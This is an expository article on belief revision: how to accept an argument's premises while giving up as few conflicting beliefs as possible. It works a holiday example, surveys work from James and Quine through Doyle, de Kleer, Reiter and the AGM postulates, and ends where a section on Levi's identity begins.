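# Accepting an Argument's Premises While Giving Up as Few Conflicting Beliefs as Possible

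## The problem: an argument whose premises contradict what one believes

Belief revision is the study of how people, or programs that store information, should change their beliefs when new information contradicts them. It became its own subject in the mid-1980s, when computer scientists who needed to update databases and philosophers studying what makes a change of mind rational found that they shared a problem. Most of this work follows a principle of economy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), one should give up beliefs only when one has to, and then as few as possible.

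In textbook cases the new information is usually a single fact, but in ordinary life it often comes as an argument, as when a colleague lays out some premises, draws a conclusion and expects agreement. The listener may find the premises credible and only then notice that they contradict things she already believed. She could accept the premises and give up a minimal set of her old beliefs to restore consistency. Whether that is a good response depends on what "minimal" means and on whether the premises deserved acceptance, and neither is obvious even when only a few beliefs are involved.

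### Beliefs as sentences

Logicians represent a belief as a sentence, which the agent (whoever holds the beliefs) either believes or does not. Lin, in *Belief Revision Theory*, distinguishes being 95% confident that it will rain tomorrow from simply believing that it will, and says that theories of belief revision deal with plain belief. Letters stand for simple sentences, ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", and → for "if … then". In classical logic, an if-then sentence is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false.

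A sentence is a logical consequence of a set of sentences, or follows from it, if every assignment of true or false to the simple statements makes the sentence true whenever it makes the whole set true. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (Heldring and Torres, 2026) uses this standard definition. A set is consistent when at least one assignment makes all its members true. Since no assignment makes an inconsistent set true, every sentence in the language follows from it. An agent who accepted all the consequences of inconsistent beliefs would therefore believe every sentence and its denial.

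A belief base is a finite list of sentences that an agent explicitly believes. A belief set also contains everything that follows from them, so it is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*. Her belief set also contains "either Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* or Charles Dickens did", which she has probably never thought about. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore read a belief set as what a person is committed to believing, which is much more than what she actually thinks.

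An argument is a consistent set of premises together with a conclusion that follows from them. Heldring and Torres also require that every premise be needed for the conclusion, while *Non-monotonic Reasoning in Deductive Argumentation* (2018) treats both this condition and consistency as optional. Consistency is required here because, if the premises contradicted each other, the listener could not accept them all without contradiction, however many old beliefs they gave up.

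Peter Gärdenfors, one of the founders of the AGM theory (the standard formal account of belief change since 1985), distinguishes three kinds of change in *Belief Revision* (1992). Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing, whether or not the result is consistent. Contraction removes enough beliefs that a given sentence no longer follows from the rest. Revision adds new information and removes old beliefs so that the result is consistent.

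Giving up a belief, called contraction, takes more than deleting it from a list. An agent who believes that today is a working day and that the shop opens on working days also believes that the shop is open, even if that sentence is not on her list. To stop believing it, she has to give up one of the two beliefs that lead to it. Revision covers only correcting a picture of the world that was wrong or incomplete. A change in the world itself, such as the shop closing at six, requires what the literature calls an update. Falappa, García and Simari draw this distinction between revision and update in *Belief Dynamics and Defeasible Argumentation in Rational Agents* before setting out their own method.

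### The holiday argument

Suppose that an agent's belief base has four sentences:

- d: today is an ordinary working day
- d→o: if today is an ordinary working day, the shop is open
- d→p: if today is an ordinary working day, the post office is open
- q: some unrelated fact, say that the agent's bicycle is green

She infers that the shop and the post office are both open. Then a neighbour offers her an argument with two premises:

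- h: today is a holiday
- h→(¬o∧¬p): if today is a holiday, neither the shop nor the post office is open

The conclusion is ¬o∧¬p, which means that both are closed. The agent finds the premises credible and adds them to her list, which now has six sentences and is inconsistent.

To locate the trouble, one looks for minimal conflicts, which are inconsistent sets of sentences that become consistent when any one member is removed. The set {d, d→o, h, h→(¬o∧¬p)} is inconsistent because d and d→o imply that the shop is open, while h and h→(¬o∧¬p) imply that it is closed. The set is also minimal. Without d, the remaining sentences are true on a holiday that is not a working day, when everything is shut. Without d→o, they are true if today is both a working day and a holiday and everything is shut. Without h, they are true on a working day that is not a holiday, when the shop is open. Without h→(¬o∧¬p),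 they are true if today is both a working day and a holiday and the shop is open. The post office yields a parallel conflict, {d, d→p, h, h→(¬o∧¬p)}.

The shop conflict and the post-office conflict are the only ones. Removing any one of d, h and h→(¬o∧¬p) leaves five sentences that are consistent together, so every conflict contains all three. Removing both d→o and d→p leaves four that are consistent together, so every conflict also contains at least one of those two.

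Any three of the six sentences are consistent, so an agent who checked her beliefs two or three at a time would never find the contradiction. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan 2026) proves more generally that, for any n ≥ 3, one can construct a set of n claims that are consistent in pairs but cannot all be true.

### Two ways out

A removal set is a set of sentences whose removal restores consistency. A set of sentences is a removal set exactly when it contains at least one sentence from every minimal conflict. If it contains no sentence from some minimal conflict, that whole conflict remains after the removal, so the remaining sentences are inconsistent. Conversely, if the remaining sentences are inconsistent, discarding them one at a time for as long as the rest stay inconsistent eventually leaves a minimal conflict that shares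 no sentence with the removed set. He and colleagues use this fact to repair collections of claims in ordinary language, and *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (2025) traces the underlying duality between conflicts and repairs to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faults.

The agent has accepted the premises, so she can only give up old beliefs. The shop conflict contains two of those, d and d→o, and the post-office conflict contains d and d→p. She must give up at least one from each pair. Her four old beliefs have sixteen subsets, and ten of these are removal sets. Eight of the ten contain d, and the other two contain both conditionals but not d.

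Most of the ten removal sets contain more sentences than necessary. Removing d and q together restores consistency, for example, but q plays no part in the conflict. A removal set is inclusion-minimal when no proper subset of it would also restore consistency. Only {d} and {d→o, d→p} are inclusion-minimal. The second set qualifies even though it has two members, because putting back either conditional would bring back a conflict. A removal set is smallest by count when no other removal set has fewer members, and only {d} meets this condition.

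| Old beliefs removed | Base afterwards | A situation that makes all of it true |
|---|---|---|
| d | d→o, d→p, q, h, h→(¬o∧¬p) | a holiday, not a working day, shop and post office closed |
| d→o and d→p | d, q, h, h→(¬o∧¬p) | a holiday that is also a working day, shop and post office closed |

After the agent removes d, the premises still give ¬o, which together with d→o implies that today is not an ordinary working day. She meant only to stop believing d, but she now has to believe ¬d instead of being undecided.

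If she drops the conditionals instead, she goes on believing that today is an ordinary working day while also believing that it is a holiday. Most people would find this absurd because they believe that holidays are not ordinary working days, but no sentence on her list connects h with d. If she had also believed h→¬d, that holidays are not ordinary working days, then d, h and h→¬d would form a third conflict. To keep d, she would have to give up three old beliefs, the two conditionals and h→¬d, while dropping d alone would still be enough.

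### What logic leaves open

This small case raises three questions: what to count in judging whether a removal is minimal, how to choose among several minimal removals, and whether the agent should have accepted the premises at all.

Inclusion and number are different standards of minimality. A removal set with the fewest sentences is always inclusion-minimal, because a set with an unnecessary member could be made smaller. But the pair of conditionals shows that an inclusion-minimal set need not have the fewest sentences. Ktari and Boujelben (2020), in *On the use of evidence theory in belief base revision*, describe both standards by what the agent keeps. Inclusion selects the subsets of the old base to which nothing more can be added consistently, and number selects only those with the most sentences.

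The result of counting depends on how the agent writes her beliefs down, even though counting looks like the stricter standard. Suppose she replaces her two conditionals with the single sentence d→(o∧p), "on working days the shop and the post office are open". Her new base has the same consequences as the old one, but it contains one minimal conflict instead of two. The inclusion-minimal removals are now {d} and {d→(o∧p)}, with one sentence each, so counting no longer favours giving up d. Inclusion can also depend on how beliefs are written down. Ktari and Boujelben compare the bases {a, b} and {a, a→b}, which have the same consequences, when the new information is ¬b. With {a, b}, the only sensible cut is b. With {a, a→b}, the agent may cut either sentence, and if she cuts a, she loses a belief she would have kept with the first base.

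Moving from the base to the belief set removes the dependence on wording, but belief sets are infinite, so counting removals no longer works. Gärdenfors admits that lost information is hard to define in precise quantitative terms, and proposes ranking beliefs by how reluctant one would be to give them up. Snaith and Reed's *Argument Revision* (2016) similarly divides the field's principles into those based on measurable effects and those based on qualitative preference. Counting removals also leaves out what the agent gains, such as the new belief ¬d.

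Even with a way to measure the size of a removal, several removals can tie for smallest. Gärdenfors gives the example of a database with four entries: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, it comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. The bird turns out to be black. Removing any one entry resolves the conflict, and no entry is a smaller removal than another. "Logical considerations alone do not tell you which beliefs to give up", Gärdenfors writes. Ties also occur in practice. *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (2026) deals with noisy statistical tests that contradict one another. In one of its worked cases, one result is faulty on its own and three others are jointly inconsistent. There are three inclusion-minimal repairs, and each removes two results.

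Gärdenfors points out that if the rule about swans goes, its weaker consequences might stay, for instance that all European swans except the one in the trap are white. Similarly, in the holiday case, a sensible person who wanted to keep d would fall back on "on working days that are not holidays, the shop is open", which follows from d→o and is compatible with the argument. That sentence is in her belief set but not in her base, so a method that only deletes sentences from the base will lose it.

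She may also decline to choose. Lin describes an agent who believes that Verdi is Italian and Bizet French, and then learns that they were compatriots. Giving up either belief would restore consistency, but the agent has no reason to favour one over the other and gives up both. It is hard to call that irrational, although it removes more than any inclusion-minimal removal would. Almeida and Casals (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *From Doyle to AGM*, that AGM theory needs a preference structure to settle such choices but offers little guidance on where the preferences come from.

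The calculations above assume that the argument's premises are kept. Without that assumption, removing any one of the four members of a minimal conflict resolves it. The inclusion-minimal removals are then {d}, {h}, {h→(¬o∧¬p)} and {d→o, d→p}, and three of them have a single member. Rejecting the neighbour's claim that today is a holiday removes one sentence, as does giving up the belief that today is a working day. So minimizing the number of sentences removed gives no reason to accept the premises. The AGM theory's success postulate requires the agent to believe the new information after a revision, while theories of non-prioritized revision let her reject some or all of it.

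Logic excludes six of the sixteen possible cuts to the agent's old beliefs and fixes what she is committed to after each of the others. It does not discriminate among the remaining ten, since throwing out all four old beliefs is as consistent as dropping d. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, traces this limit to a confusion between reasoning, which is a procedure for changing one's view, and argument or proof, which only shows what implies what. From "p" and "if p then q" it always follows that q. It does not follow that someone who believes both should come to believe q, because q may be absurd given everything else she believes, and then she ought to abandon one of the premises. Harman is not even sure that consistency is required in every case. A person who finds a contradiction among her beliefs and sees no easy way out may do best to live with it for a while and keep it from spreading.

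### Accepting the conclusion, accepting the premises

Suppose the neighbour had told the agent only that the shop and the post office are closed, and she had believed it. Her old beliefs would conflict with ¬o∧¬p in the same two places, so her inclusion-minimal removals would again be {d} and {d→o, d→p}. As far as these four beliefs go, accepting the premises doesn't require her to give up more than accepting the conclusion alone would.

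The difference appears when she has other beliefs that bear on holidays. Let her base also contain t, that the commuter bus is running today, and h→¬t, that it does not run on holidays. The conclusion alone conflicts with neither sentence. Accepting h creates a new conflict, {h, h→¬t, t}, so she must give up t or h→¬t in addition to whatever she does about d. There are now four inclusion-minimal removals, and two tie for the fewest sentences: {d, t} and {d, h→¬t}. The conclusion follows from the premises but not the reverse, since a strike or a flood would also close the shop. Someone who believes only the conclusion therefore commits herself to less and may have less to retract, but she also understands less about why the shop is closed.

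An agent who rejects the conclusion must also reject a premise. If she insists that the shop is open, she must deny that today is a holiday or that holidays close shops, because accepting both would make her beliefs contradictory again. This is part of why it is worthwhile for a speaker to give reasons. The method of Falappa and colleagues takes this kind of input, a set of supporting sentences together with what they support, and can remove both old and new sentences.

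Storing the premises rather than only the conclusion also affects later revisions. Suppose the agent dropped d, and the neighbour then finds that he misread the calendar and today is not a holiday. If she had stored only the conclusion, ¬o∧¬p would remain as an independent belief, and she would still think the shop closed. If she had stored the premises, she would remove h and everything that depended on it, including the closed shop, the closed post office and the inference to ¬d. But she would not regain d, the belief that today is an ordinary working day, because nothing on her list records that she dropped it to make room for h.

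## 1907 to 1987: from conservative maxims to the first programs that retract beliefs

### Conservatism as a maxim

The advice to disturb one's beliefs as little as possible is much older than the formal study of belief revision. In *Pragmatism* (1907), the American philosopher William James describes a person who meets a fact that contradicts their existing opinions. The person tries to keep as many of those opinions as possible, changing one and then another until an idea reconciles the new fact with the old opinions with the least disturbance to them. James adds that some opinions resist change much more than others, and that even a violent upheaval leaves most of a person's old beliefs in place.

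His example is radium, which gives off heat with no visible source and so seemed to violate the conservation of energy. Physicists saved the principle by stretching their idea of energy just enough to include energy stored inside the atoms from the start, a view that gained support when William Ramsay found that radium produces helium. A method that only deletes sentences from a list could not have found this repair, because it required the new idea of hidden energy. James was describing what people do, and he offered no way to measure how much a change disturbs existing beliefs.

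W. V. Quine asked which belief is to blame when an expectation fails. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) he argues that experience tests a body of beliefs as a whole, so we can keep any sentence by making drastic enough changes elsewhere. In practice, we choose what to change by preferring to disturb the whole as little as possible. Someone who finds no brick houses on Elm Street gives up a belief about Elm Street and leaves physics alone. Quine later called this the maxim of "minimum mutilation". He seems to have measured mutilation by how far a change spreads rather than by counting sentences, since revising a law of physics would force changes in a great many other beliefs. He also wanted beliefs to be simple, but he gave no rule for when the simplest repair is not the most conservative one.

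### Ramsey's test

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, used conservative change differently in a footnote to his 1929 essay "General Propositions and Causality". He wrote that when two people argue about whether q will happen if p does, and both are unsure about p, they add p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge and then argue about q. Philosophers turned the footnote into the Ramsey test, by which one accepts "if p, then q" if and only if one would accept q after adding p.

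Ramsey limited the footnote to people who are in doubt about p. He thought that for someone certain that p is false, the question loses its meaning, except as a question about what follows from certain laws or hypotheses. His version therefore leaves out the case in which adding p causes a contradiction. Robert Stalnaker covered this case in 1968 by having the person add p, make whatever adjustments consistency requires without changing p, and then check whether q holds. The answer depends on which adjustments the person makes. In the holiday case, the agent who would drop d, the belief that today is an ordinary working day, accepts "if today is a holiday, it is not a working day". The agent who would drop d→o and d→p, her beliefs that the shop and the post office open on working days, accepts "if today is a holiday, it is a working day".

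The extended test also clashes with a natural rule, that a person who learns something compatible with her beliefs keeps all of them. Suppose one agent believes that the shop is open and has no view on whether today is a holiday. If she learned that it was, she would still believe the shop is open, so by the test she accepts "if today is a holiday, the shop is open". A second agent believes only that today is not both a holiday and a day when the shop is open. By the same reasoning he accepts "if today is a holiday, the shop is closed". Someone who holds all the beliefs of both, conditionals included, is consistent as long as she thinks today is not a holiday. But if she learned that it was, she would have to believe the shop both open and closed. In 1986 Gärdenfors proved the general result that the test and the rule cannot both hold if the conditionals that pass the test count as ordinary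 beliefs.

### Rescher's maximal consistent subsets

Nicholas Rescher turned the maxim into a procedure. In *Hypothetical Reasoning* (1964), he studied suppositions that contradict one's beliefs and proposed dividing the conflicting sentences into maximal consistent subsets. A consistent subset is maximal if adding any of the remaining sentences would create a contradiction. In a 1970 paper, Rescher and Ruth Manor defined two kinds of consequence. A strong consequence follows from every maximal consistent subset, and a weak consequence follows from at least one.

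The two differ greatly in the holiday case. If the agent treats all six sentences alike, there are four maximal consistent subsets, one for each inclusion-minimal removal. Only q, the belief about her bicycle, is on her list and belongs to all four. On the strong reading she therefore ends with no view on whether today is a holiday or whether the shop is open, so the only effect of the neighbour's argument is to unsettle her beliefs.

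If she holds the neighbour's premises fixed, two subsets remain. Both imply that today is a holiday and that the shop and post office are closed. One implies d and the other ¬d, so on the strong reading she suspends judgement about the working day. She also loses both conditionals, since neither follows from the subset that contains d. She therefore gives up more than either minimal removal requires. On the weak reading she may assert d and may also assert ¬d, so she cannot believe all the weak consequences together.

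Rescher wanted to narrow the choice by ranking the sentences, for example with general laws above particular facts, and preferring the subsets that keep the higher-ranking ones. Logic can't supply the ranking, which has to come from a judgement about which kinds of belief are more fundamental.

### Doyle's recorded reasons

In the 1970s the question became practical for people writing programs that reason by making assumptions. When an assumption leads to a contradiction, the crudest remedy is to undo the most recent assumption and everything after it, including results unrelated to the contradiction. Stallman and Sussman, in *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis*, avoided this by recording, for each deduced fact, the facts and the rule that produced it. When a guess about a transistor's state led to a contradiction, their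 program followed the records back to the guesses responsible and left the others alone.

Jon Doyle made this record-keeping into a separate module that could serve any reasoning program. In *Truth Maintenance*, McAllester (1990) traces the idea to Doyle's 1978 master's thesis at MIT. Doyle published the system in 1979. Each sentence the program might believe is a node, and each node has a list of justifications. A justification names some nodes that must be believed and, in some cases, others that must not be. A node is "in", or believed, when at least one of its justifications holds, and otherwise it is "out". Being out is different from being false, since a sentence and its denial can both be out.

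A premise has a justification with no conditions, so it is always in. An assumption is in because something else is out, as when the agent believes d because she has no reason to believe ¬d. The table applies this to the holiday case, with the two conditionals as premises and d as an assumption, and adds the belief m that the market square is busy.

| Node | Justification | Before the argument | After it |
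|---|---|---|---|
| d | ¬d is out | in | out |
| d→o, d→p | premises | in | in |
| o | d and d→o | in | out |
| p | d and d→p | in | out |
| m | d; also, the agent can see a crowd | in | in |
| h, h→(¬o∧¬p) | premises, once the neighbour has spoken | out | in |
| ¬o, ¬p | h and h→(¬o∧¬p) | out | in |
| ¬d | none at first; later, the other beliefs behind the contradiction | out | in |

When the neighbour's premises come in, ¬o comes in too, while o is still in. The module does no logic, so the reasoning program has to report that o and ¬o are contradictory. The module then traces the justifications of both back to d, d→o, h and h→(¬o∧¬p), and looks among these for assumptions, finding only d. To remove d, the module gives ¬d a justification consisting of the other three beliefs, which together rule d out. Once ¬d is in, d goes out, and o and p go out with it because neither has any other support.

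The belief that the market square is busy also rested on d, but it stays in because the agent can see the crowd. Doyle's module has to avoid circular support here. If the agent believed the café was open because the market was busy, and that the market was busy because the café was open, each belief could keep the other in after every independent reason had gone. The module therefore sets aside all the nodes that depended on the lost belief and restores only those whose support isn't circular.

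The records also let the agent recover d when the neighbour admits misreading the calendar, which a plain list of sentences would not allow. Withdrawing h invalidates the justification of ¬d, so ¬d goes out and d comes back in, along with the beliefs that the shop and the post office are open.

Something similar happens when a retraction turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose the conditionals were also assumptions and the module removed d→o after finding both o and ¬o. The post office would still cause a contradiction, and this time the module might remove d. But the recorded argument against d→o relied on d, so it would no longer hold and d→o would return. The agent would end up giving up only d.

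The records can't provide a reason for giving up d rather than d→o. Doyle's program never retracted premises. It chose arbitrarily which assumption to retract, though Doyle conceded that harder problems needed a guided choice. Whoever entered the conditionals as premises and d as an assumption had therefore already determined that d would be retracted.

### De Kleer's sets of assumptions

Doyle's module maintains one state of belief at a time, so to compare two ways out of a contradiction it has to retract one set of beliefs and rebuild the other. Johan de Kleer removed this limitation in 1986 with a system that keeps the alternatives at the same time. Each node carries a label, which lists the minimal consistent sets of assumptions from which the node follows. *Argument Calculus and Networks* (Darwiche 1993) gives an example in which "the grass is wet" follows from the assumptions that it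 rained and that rain wets the grass, from the assumptions that the sprinkler was on and that sprinklers wet the grass, or from a direct assumption that the grass is wet. Its label therefore contains these three sets.

De Kleer's system also stores each inconsistent set of assumptions it finds as a "nogood", and deletes from every label any set that contains one. If the neighbour's premises are fixed and the agent's four old beliefs are assumptions, then {d, d→o} is a nogood, because it implies that the shop is open and the premises alone imply that it is closed. The set {d, d→p} is also a nogood, for the same reason applied to the post office. These two sets are the old beliefs in the two minimal conflicts. After the deletions, the labels of o and p are empty, since no consistent set of the agent's assumptions supports either. The label of ¬d contains {d→o} and {d→p}, because each conditional,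 together with the premises, implies that today is not a working day.

The nogoods rule out six of the sixteen combinations of old beliefs, and a program can move among the other ten without redoing any inference. But the number of combinations doubles with each new assumption, so twenty assumptions give more than a million. Storing only the smallest sets helps a great deal, although in the worst case the labels still grow exponentially. The system also doesn't rank the ten remaining combinations, so the program that uses it has to choose one.

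### Reiter's theorem and search tree

Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, formalized the link between conflicts and repairs while asking how to find the faulty parts of a machine. He starts with a description of how the machine works, an observation, and an assumption for each component that it is functioning normally. If these contradict one another, one keeps the description and the observation and retracts some of the assumptions. Reiter notes that retracting all of them would always restore consistency. To exclude this, he adopts the Principle of Parsimony, by which a diagnosis blames only a minimal set of components. A listener who accepts an argument is in the same position, with the premises in place of the observation and her old beliefs in place of the assumptions.

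Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts. A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave some conflict without one. In one of his examples, a circuit of five gates that adds binary digits produces two wrong outputs when given the inputs 1, 0 and 1. The minimal conflicts are {X1, X2} and {X1, A2, O1}, each a group of gates that cannot all be working. The three diagnoses are {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}, which are all the minimal hitting sets of these two conflicts.

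He also proves that the components a diagnosis treats as normal logically determine that the others are faulty. The same reasoning applies to beliefs. If a removal set is inclusion-minimal, putting back any one of its sentences restores the inconsistency, so the sentences that remain imply the denial of each sentence removed. This is why the agent who only wanted to stop believing d ended up committed to ¬d. An agent who wants to be undecided about a sentence she gives up therefore has to remove more than a minimal set.

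Listing every conflict in advance would take a lot of computation, so Reiter's search tree finds conflicts only as they are needed. It uses a checker, a program that tests whether sentences are consistent and returns a conflict if they are not. With the premises fixed, the method handles the holiday case as follows.

1. The checker tests all four old beliefs and returns the conflict {d, d→o}. The tree grows one branch for removing d and one for removing d→o.
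2. On the branch that removes d, the checker finds the other three beliefs consistent with the premises. The branch ends, and {d} is a minimal repair.
3. On the branch that removes d→o, the checker returns the conflict {d, d→p}, and two further branches grow.
4. One of these removes d as well as d→o. Since {d} is already a repair, this one cannot be minimal, and the method closes the branch without a test.
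5. The other removes both conditionals. The checker finds d and q consistent with the premises, so {d→o, d→p} is a minimal repair.

The search takes four consistency tests instead of the sixteen needed to test every subset of the old beliefs. Reiter's original method could miss repairs when the checker returned conflicts larger than necessary, and other researchers corrected this in 1989.

Because the tree grows level by level, it produces the smallest repairs first, and one can stop early if large repairs seem too unlikely to matter. Reiter justifies preferring small repairs on the grounds that components normally fail independently, so a single fault is more likely than several. If each component fails one time in a hundred, a particular component is 99 times as likely to be the only fault as to be faulty together with one particular other. The argument carries over to beliefs only if they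 go wrong independently and about equally often. The agent may well have learned both conditionals from the same old sign in a shop window, in which case both would be wrong together. Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams, who independently arrived at the same characterization of diagnoses, computed the probability of each diagnosis instead of relying on its size. *DynamicHS* (2020), a refinement of Reiter's tree, still treats the fewest components and the highest probability as separate criteria for choosing among minimal diagnoses.

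New evidence can also rule out every minimal repair at once. Reiter describes a device with three multipliers and two adders in which one output is 10 and should be 12. There are four diagnoses, two with a single faulty component and two with a faulty pair. Under each of them, the second multiplier's output is either 4 or 6. If a measurement gives 5, all four are ruled out and replaced by four new diagnoses, each with three faulty components. An agent who made the smallest change at every step could therefore find later that she had given up too little, even if she had considered all the earlier evidence carefully.

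Reiter ends by relating his theory to Matthew Ginsberg's logic of counterfactual conditionals, in which one evaluates a supposition by looking at the largest parts of one's beliefs that are compatible with it. He shows that the two agree in standard logic if the description of the machine is protected from revision. Finding what has gone wrong given p is then the same calculation as deciding what would be true if p, which was Ramsey's problem.

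### Inserting a fact into a database

Ronald Fagin, Jeffrey Ullman and Moshe Vardi had reached a similar definition a few years earlier while working on a more mundane problem, what to delete from a database when a user inserts a fact that contradicts its contents. *On the Semantics of Updates in Databases* (1983) treats the database as a list of sentences and compares the possible results. One result is better than another if it deletes only some of the sentences the other deletes. If both delete the same sentences, the one that adds less is better. Each best result combines the new fact with a part of the old list that is consistent with it and can't be enlarged without contradiction. These results correspond to the inclusion-minimal removals.

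Minimal deletion alone can give answers that no database user would want. Suppose the list contains "Smith works in Toys" and "nobody works in two departments", and the user inserts "Smith works in Sales". Deleting either the old fact about Smith or the rule restores consistency, and either deletion removes just one sentence. But the rule is there to govern what users may enter, and a system that dropped it whenever someone changed jobs would be useless. Fagin and colleagues therefore let sentences have priorities. The system keeps as many as it can of the highest-priority sentences, then as many as it can of the next group, and so on. If the rule ranks above the facts, the system deletes only "Smith works in Toys". In the holiday case, ranking the conditionals above d makes the agent give up only d, and the opposite ranking makes the agent give up both conditionals.

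John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, commented on a preliminary version in McCarthy (1983), *Notes on "On the semantics of updates in databases"*. He observes that the operations produce sets of databases instead of a single one, since several results can be equally good. He approves of keeping the listed sentences distinct from their consequences, because this lets some carry more weight than others, but suspects that the database needs still more structure. He also recalls that Thomas Jefferson found it easier to believe that two scientists from New England were lying than that stones had dropped out of the sky. Jefferson ranked a law of nature above testimony, much as a database designer ranks rules above entries, and so rejected a true report about a meteorite. Likewise, a system that ranks "all European swans are white" highest has to conclude that the black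 swan from Sweden is not a swan, that it is not Swedish, or that Sweden is not in Europe.

Database researchers still use priorities. Bienvenu and Bourgaux (2023), in *Inconsistency Handling in Prioritized Databases with Universal Constraints*, specify preferences between individual repair actions and allow a repair to add facts as well as delete them. If every manager must be on the staff list and one is missing, a repair can add the name instead of deleting the manager's record. James's physicists made a similar repair when they placed the missing energy inside the atom, but in a database the facts that might be added are known in advance.

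Such priorities were an input to the system, as were Rescher's rankings and Doyle's division between premises and assumptions. Almeida and Casals conclude that the early programs were practical but had no systematic theory to ensure rational behaviour or provide standards for judging it. An agent might give up d when the neighbour mentions the holiday first, but give up both conditionals when he states the same premises in the opposite order. Each removal is inclusion-minimal and restores consistency, so both are acceptable under Rescher's procedure, de Kleer's labels and Reiter's theorem. Her way of choosing is plainly flawed, but none of these methods included conditions that a rational choice of what to retract must meet.

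## 1981 to 1987: the AGM theory of contraction and revision

### From legal codes to beliefs

The search for such conditions began partly when Carlos Alchourrón, a logician and legal philosopher in Buenos Aires, asked what happens to a legal code if the legislature repeals something the code implies but does not state. Suppose that one by-law charges every vehicle that enters a park and another counts bicycles as vehicles. If the council then decides that cyclists need not pay, it has to amend at least one of the by-laws, but the decision does not determine which. *Carlos Alchourrón y la inteligencia artificial* (2006) compares this problem, in which one repeal has several possible outcomes, to the contraction of a set of beliefs.

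David Makinson, an Australian logician who taught at the American University of Beirut, met Alchourrón when he gave a talk on the logic of obligation in Buenos Aires. In a memoir in *David Makinson on Classical Methods for Non-Classical Problems*, edited by Hansson (2014), he recalls that he first dismissed repeal as a practical matter to settle case by case, but slowly realized that a logician could still ask how the repeal of one item should relate to the repeal of another. In their 1981 paper, "Hierarchies of Regulations and Their Logic", they used an ordering of the rules in a code to resolve contradictions and ambiguous repeals. Makinson says in *David Makinson*, an annotated list of his own publications, that the initial ideas for the later work on belief came from this paper. In 1982 the two published a study of contractions that keep a single largest part of a theory, now called maxichoice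 contractions.

Gärdenfors came to the subject through his work on conditional sentences. He wanted to explain them by Ramsey's test, which requires an account of how people adjust their beliefs to a supposition. He listed postulates, which are conditions that every rational adjustment should meet, instead of constructing an adjustment. In 1986 he proved that this plan for explaining conditionals would not work, but the postulates did not depend on it.

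Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson joined the two lines of work in *On the logic of theory change* (1985), which they had submitted in October 1983. They defined a broader class of contractions than the 1982 paper had studied and proved that these are exactly the contractions that satisfy Gärdenfors's postulates. The AGM theory takes its name from their initials.

### Six postulates for contraction

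The theory represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set K, which contains everything that follows from it. Here x and y stand for any sentences, and Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of A, so K = Cn(K) and Cn(∅) is the set of logical truths. K+x is the expansion of K by x, and K÷x is the belief set that remains after the agent gives up x. Gärdenfors's six basic postulates for contraction are as follows.

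| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K÷x = Cn(K÷x) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | If x is not a logical truth, x ∉ K÷x | The agent no longer believes x. |
| Inclusion | K÷x ⊆ K | She acquires no new beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If x ∉ K, then K÷x = K | If she did not believe x, nothing changes. |
| Extensionality | If x and y are logically equivalent, K÷x = K÷y | The wording of x makes no difference. |
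| Recovery | K ⊆ (K÷x)+x | If she adds x back, she regains all her old beliefs. |

Success makes an exception for logical truths because every belief set contains them.

Recovery is meant to prevent unnecessary losses. An agent who kept only the logical truths whenever she gave up a belief would satisfy the other five postulates. Recovery rules her out, because adding the abandoned belief x back to the logical truths gives her only the consequences of x. As Doyle explains in *Reason maintenance and belief revision* (1992), the three founders wanted to capture conservative change without committing to any one measure of its size.

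### Partial meet contraction

The 1985 paper gives a three-step method for contraction, which the postulates do not provide. For example, suppose an agent's vocabulary has only two simple sentences, d (today is an ordinary working day) and o (the shop is open), and she believes both. If equivalent sentences count as one, the vocabulary yields sixteen sentences, and she believes the eight that are true when d and o are both true. She now has to give up o.

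1. She finds the remainders, the largest parts of K that do not imply o. There are two. One consists of d and everything that follows from it. The other consists of d↔o, "the shop is open if and only if today is an ordinary working day", and everything that follows from that.
2. A selection function picks at least one remainder, ideally the ones most worth keeping.
3. She keeps the sentences that belong to every remainder picked.

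If she picks one remainder, she keeps four of her eight beliefs. If she picks both, she keeps only what they share, which is o→d ("if the shop is open, today is an ordinary working day") and the logical truths. In symbols, the set of remainders is K⊥x, the selection function is γ, and K÷x = ⋂γ(K⊥x), where ⋂ stands for the intersection, or common part. The "meet" in "partial meet" is another word for intersection. When x is a logical truth, there are no remainders and K stays as it is.

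Counting beliefs can't help an agent choose between the remainders of a belief set. To stop believing x, she has to admit as possible at least one situation in which x is false, and each remainder admits exactly one. With a finite vocabulary, every additional situation halves the number of sentences that are true in all the situations she admits, so every remainder keeps exactly half of K. Counting did help in the holiday case, where it was applied to the agent's list of beliefs and giving up d lost fewer of them than giving up two conditionals.

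### The representation theorem

The main result of the 1985 paper, a representation theorem, is that an operation on a belief set satisfies the six postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction. Although the postulates don't mention remainders or selection functions, anyone who accepts the postulates is committed to contracting as if by the three steps.

The harder half of the proof starts from an operation that satisfies the postulates and finds a selection function for it. The function picks every remainder that contains K÷x. The intersection of these remainders contains K÷x, so it remains to show that it contains nothing more. Suppose that K contains x and that y is a belief lost in the contraction. Recovery implies that K÷x contains x→y, since otherwise adding x would not bring y back. Adding y→x to K÷x does not produce a set that implies x. If it did, K÷x would contain x∨y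 ("x or y"), which together with x→y gives y, and K÷x does not contain y. One can therefore extend the enlarged set to a remainder. This remainder contains y→x, so it cannot also contain y without implying x. The function selects it because it contains K÷x, so y is not in the intersection.

The theorem does not specify which selection function to use, so the six postulates allow more than one rational contraction. They also allow the choice of remainders to differ for each sentence the agent might give up.

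### Revision by Levi's identity

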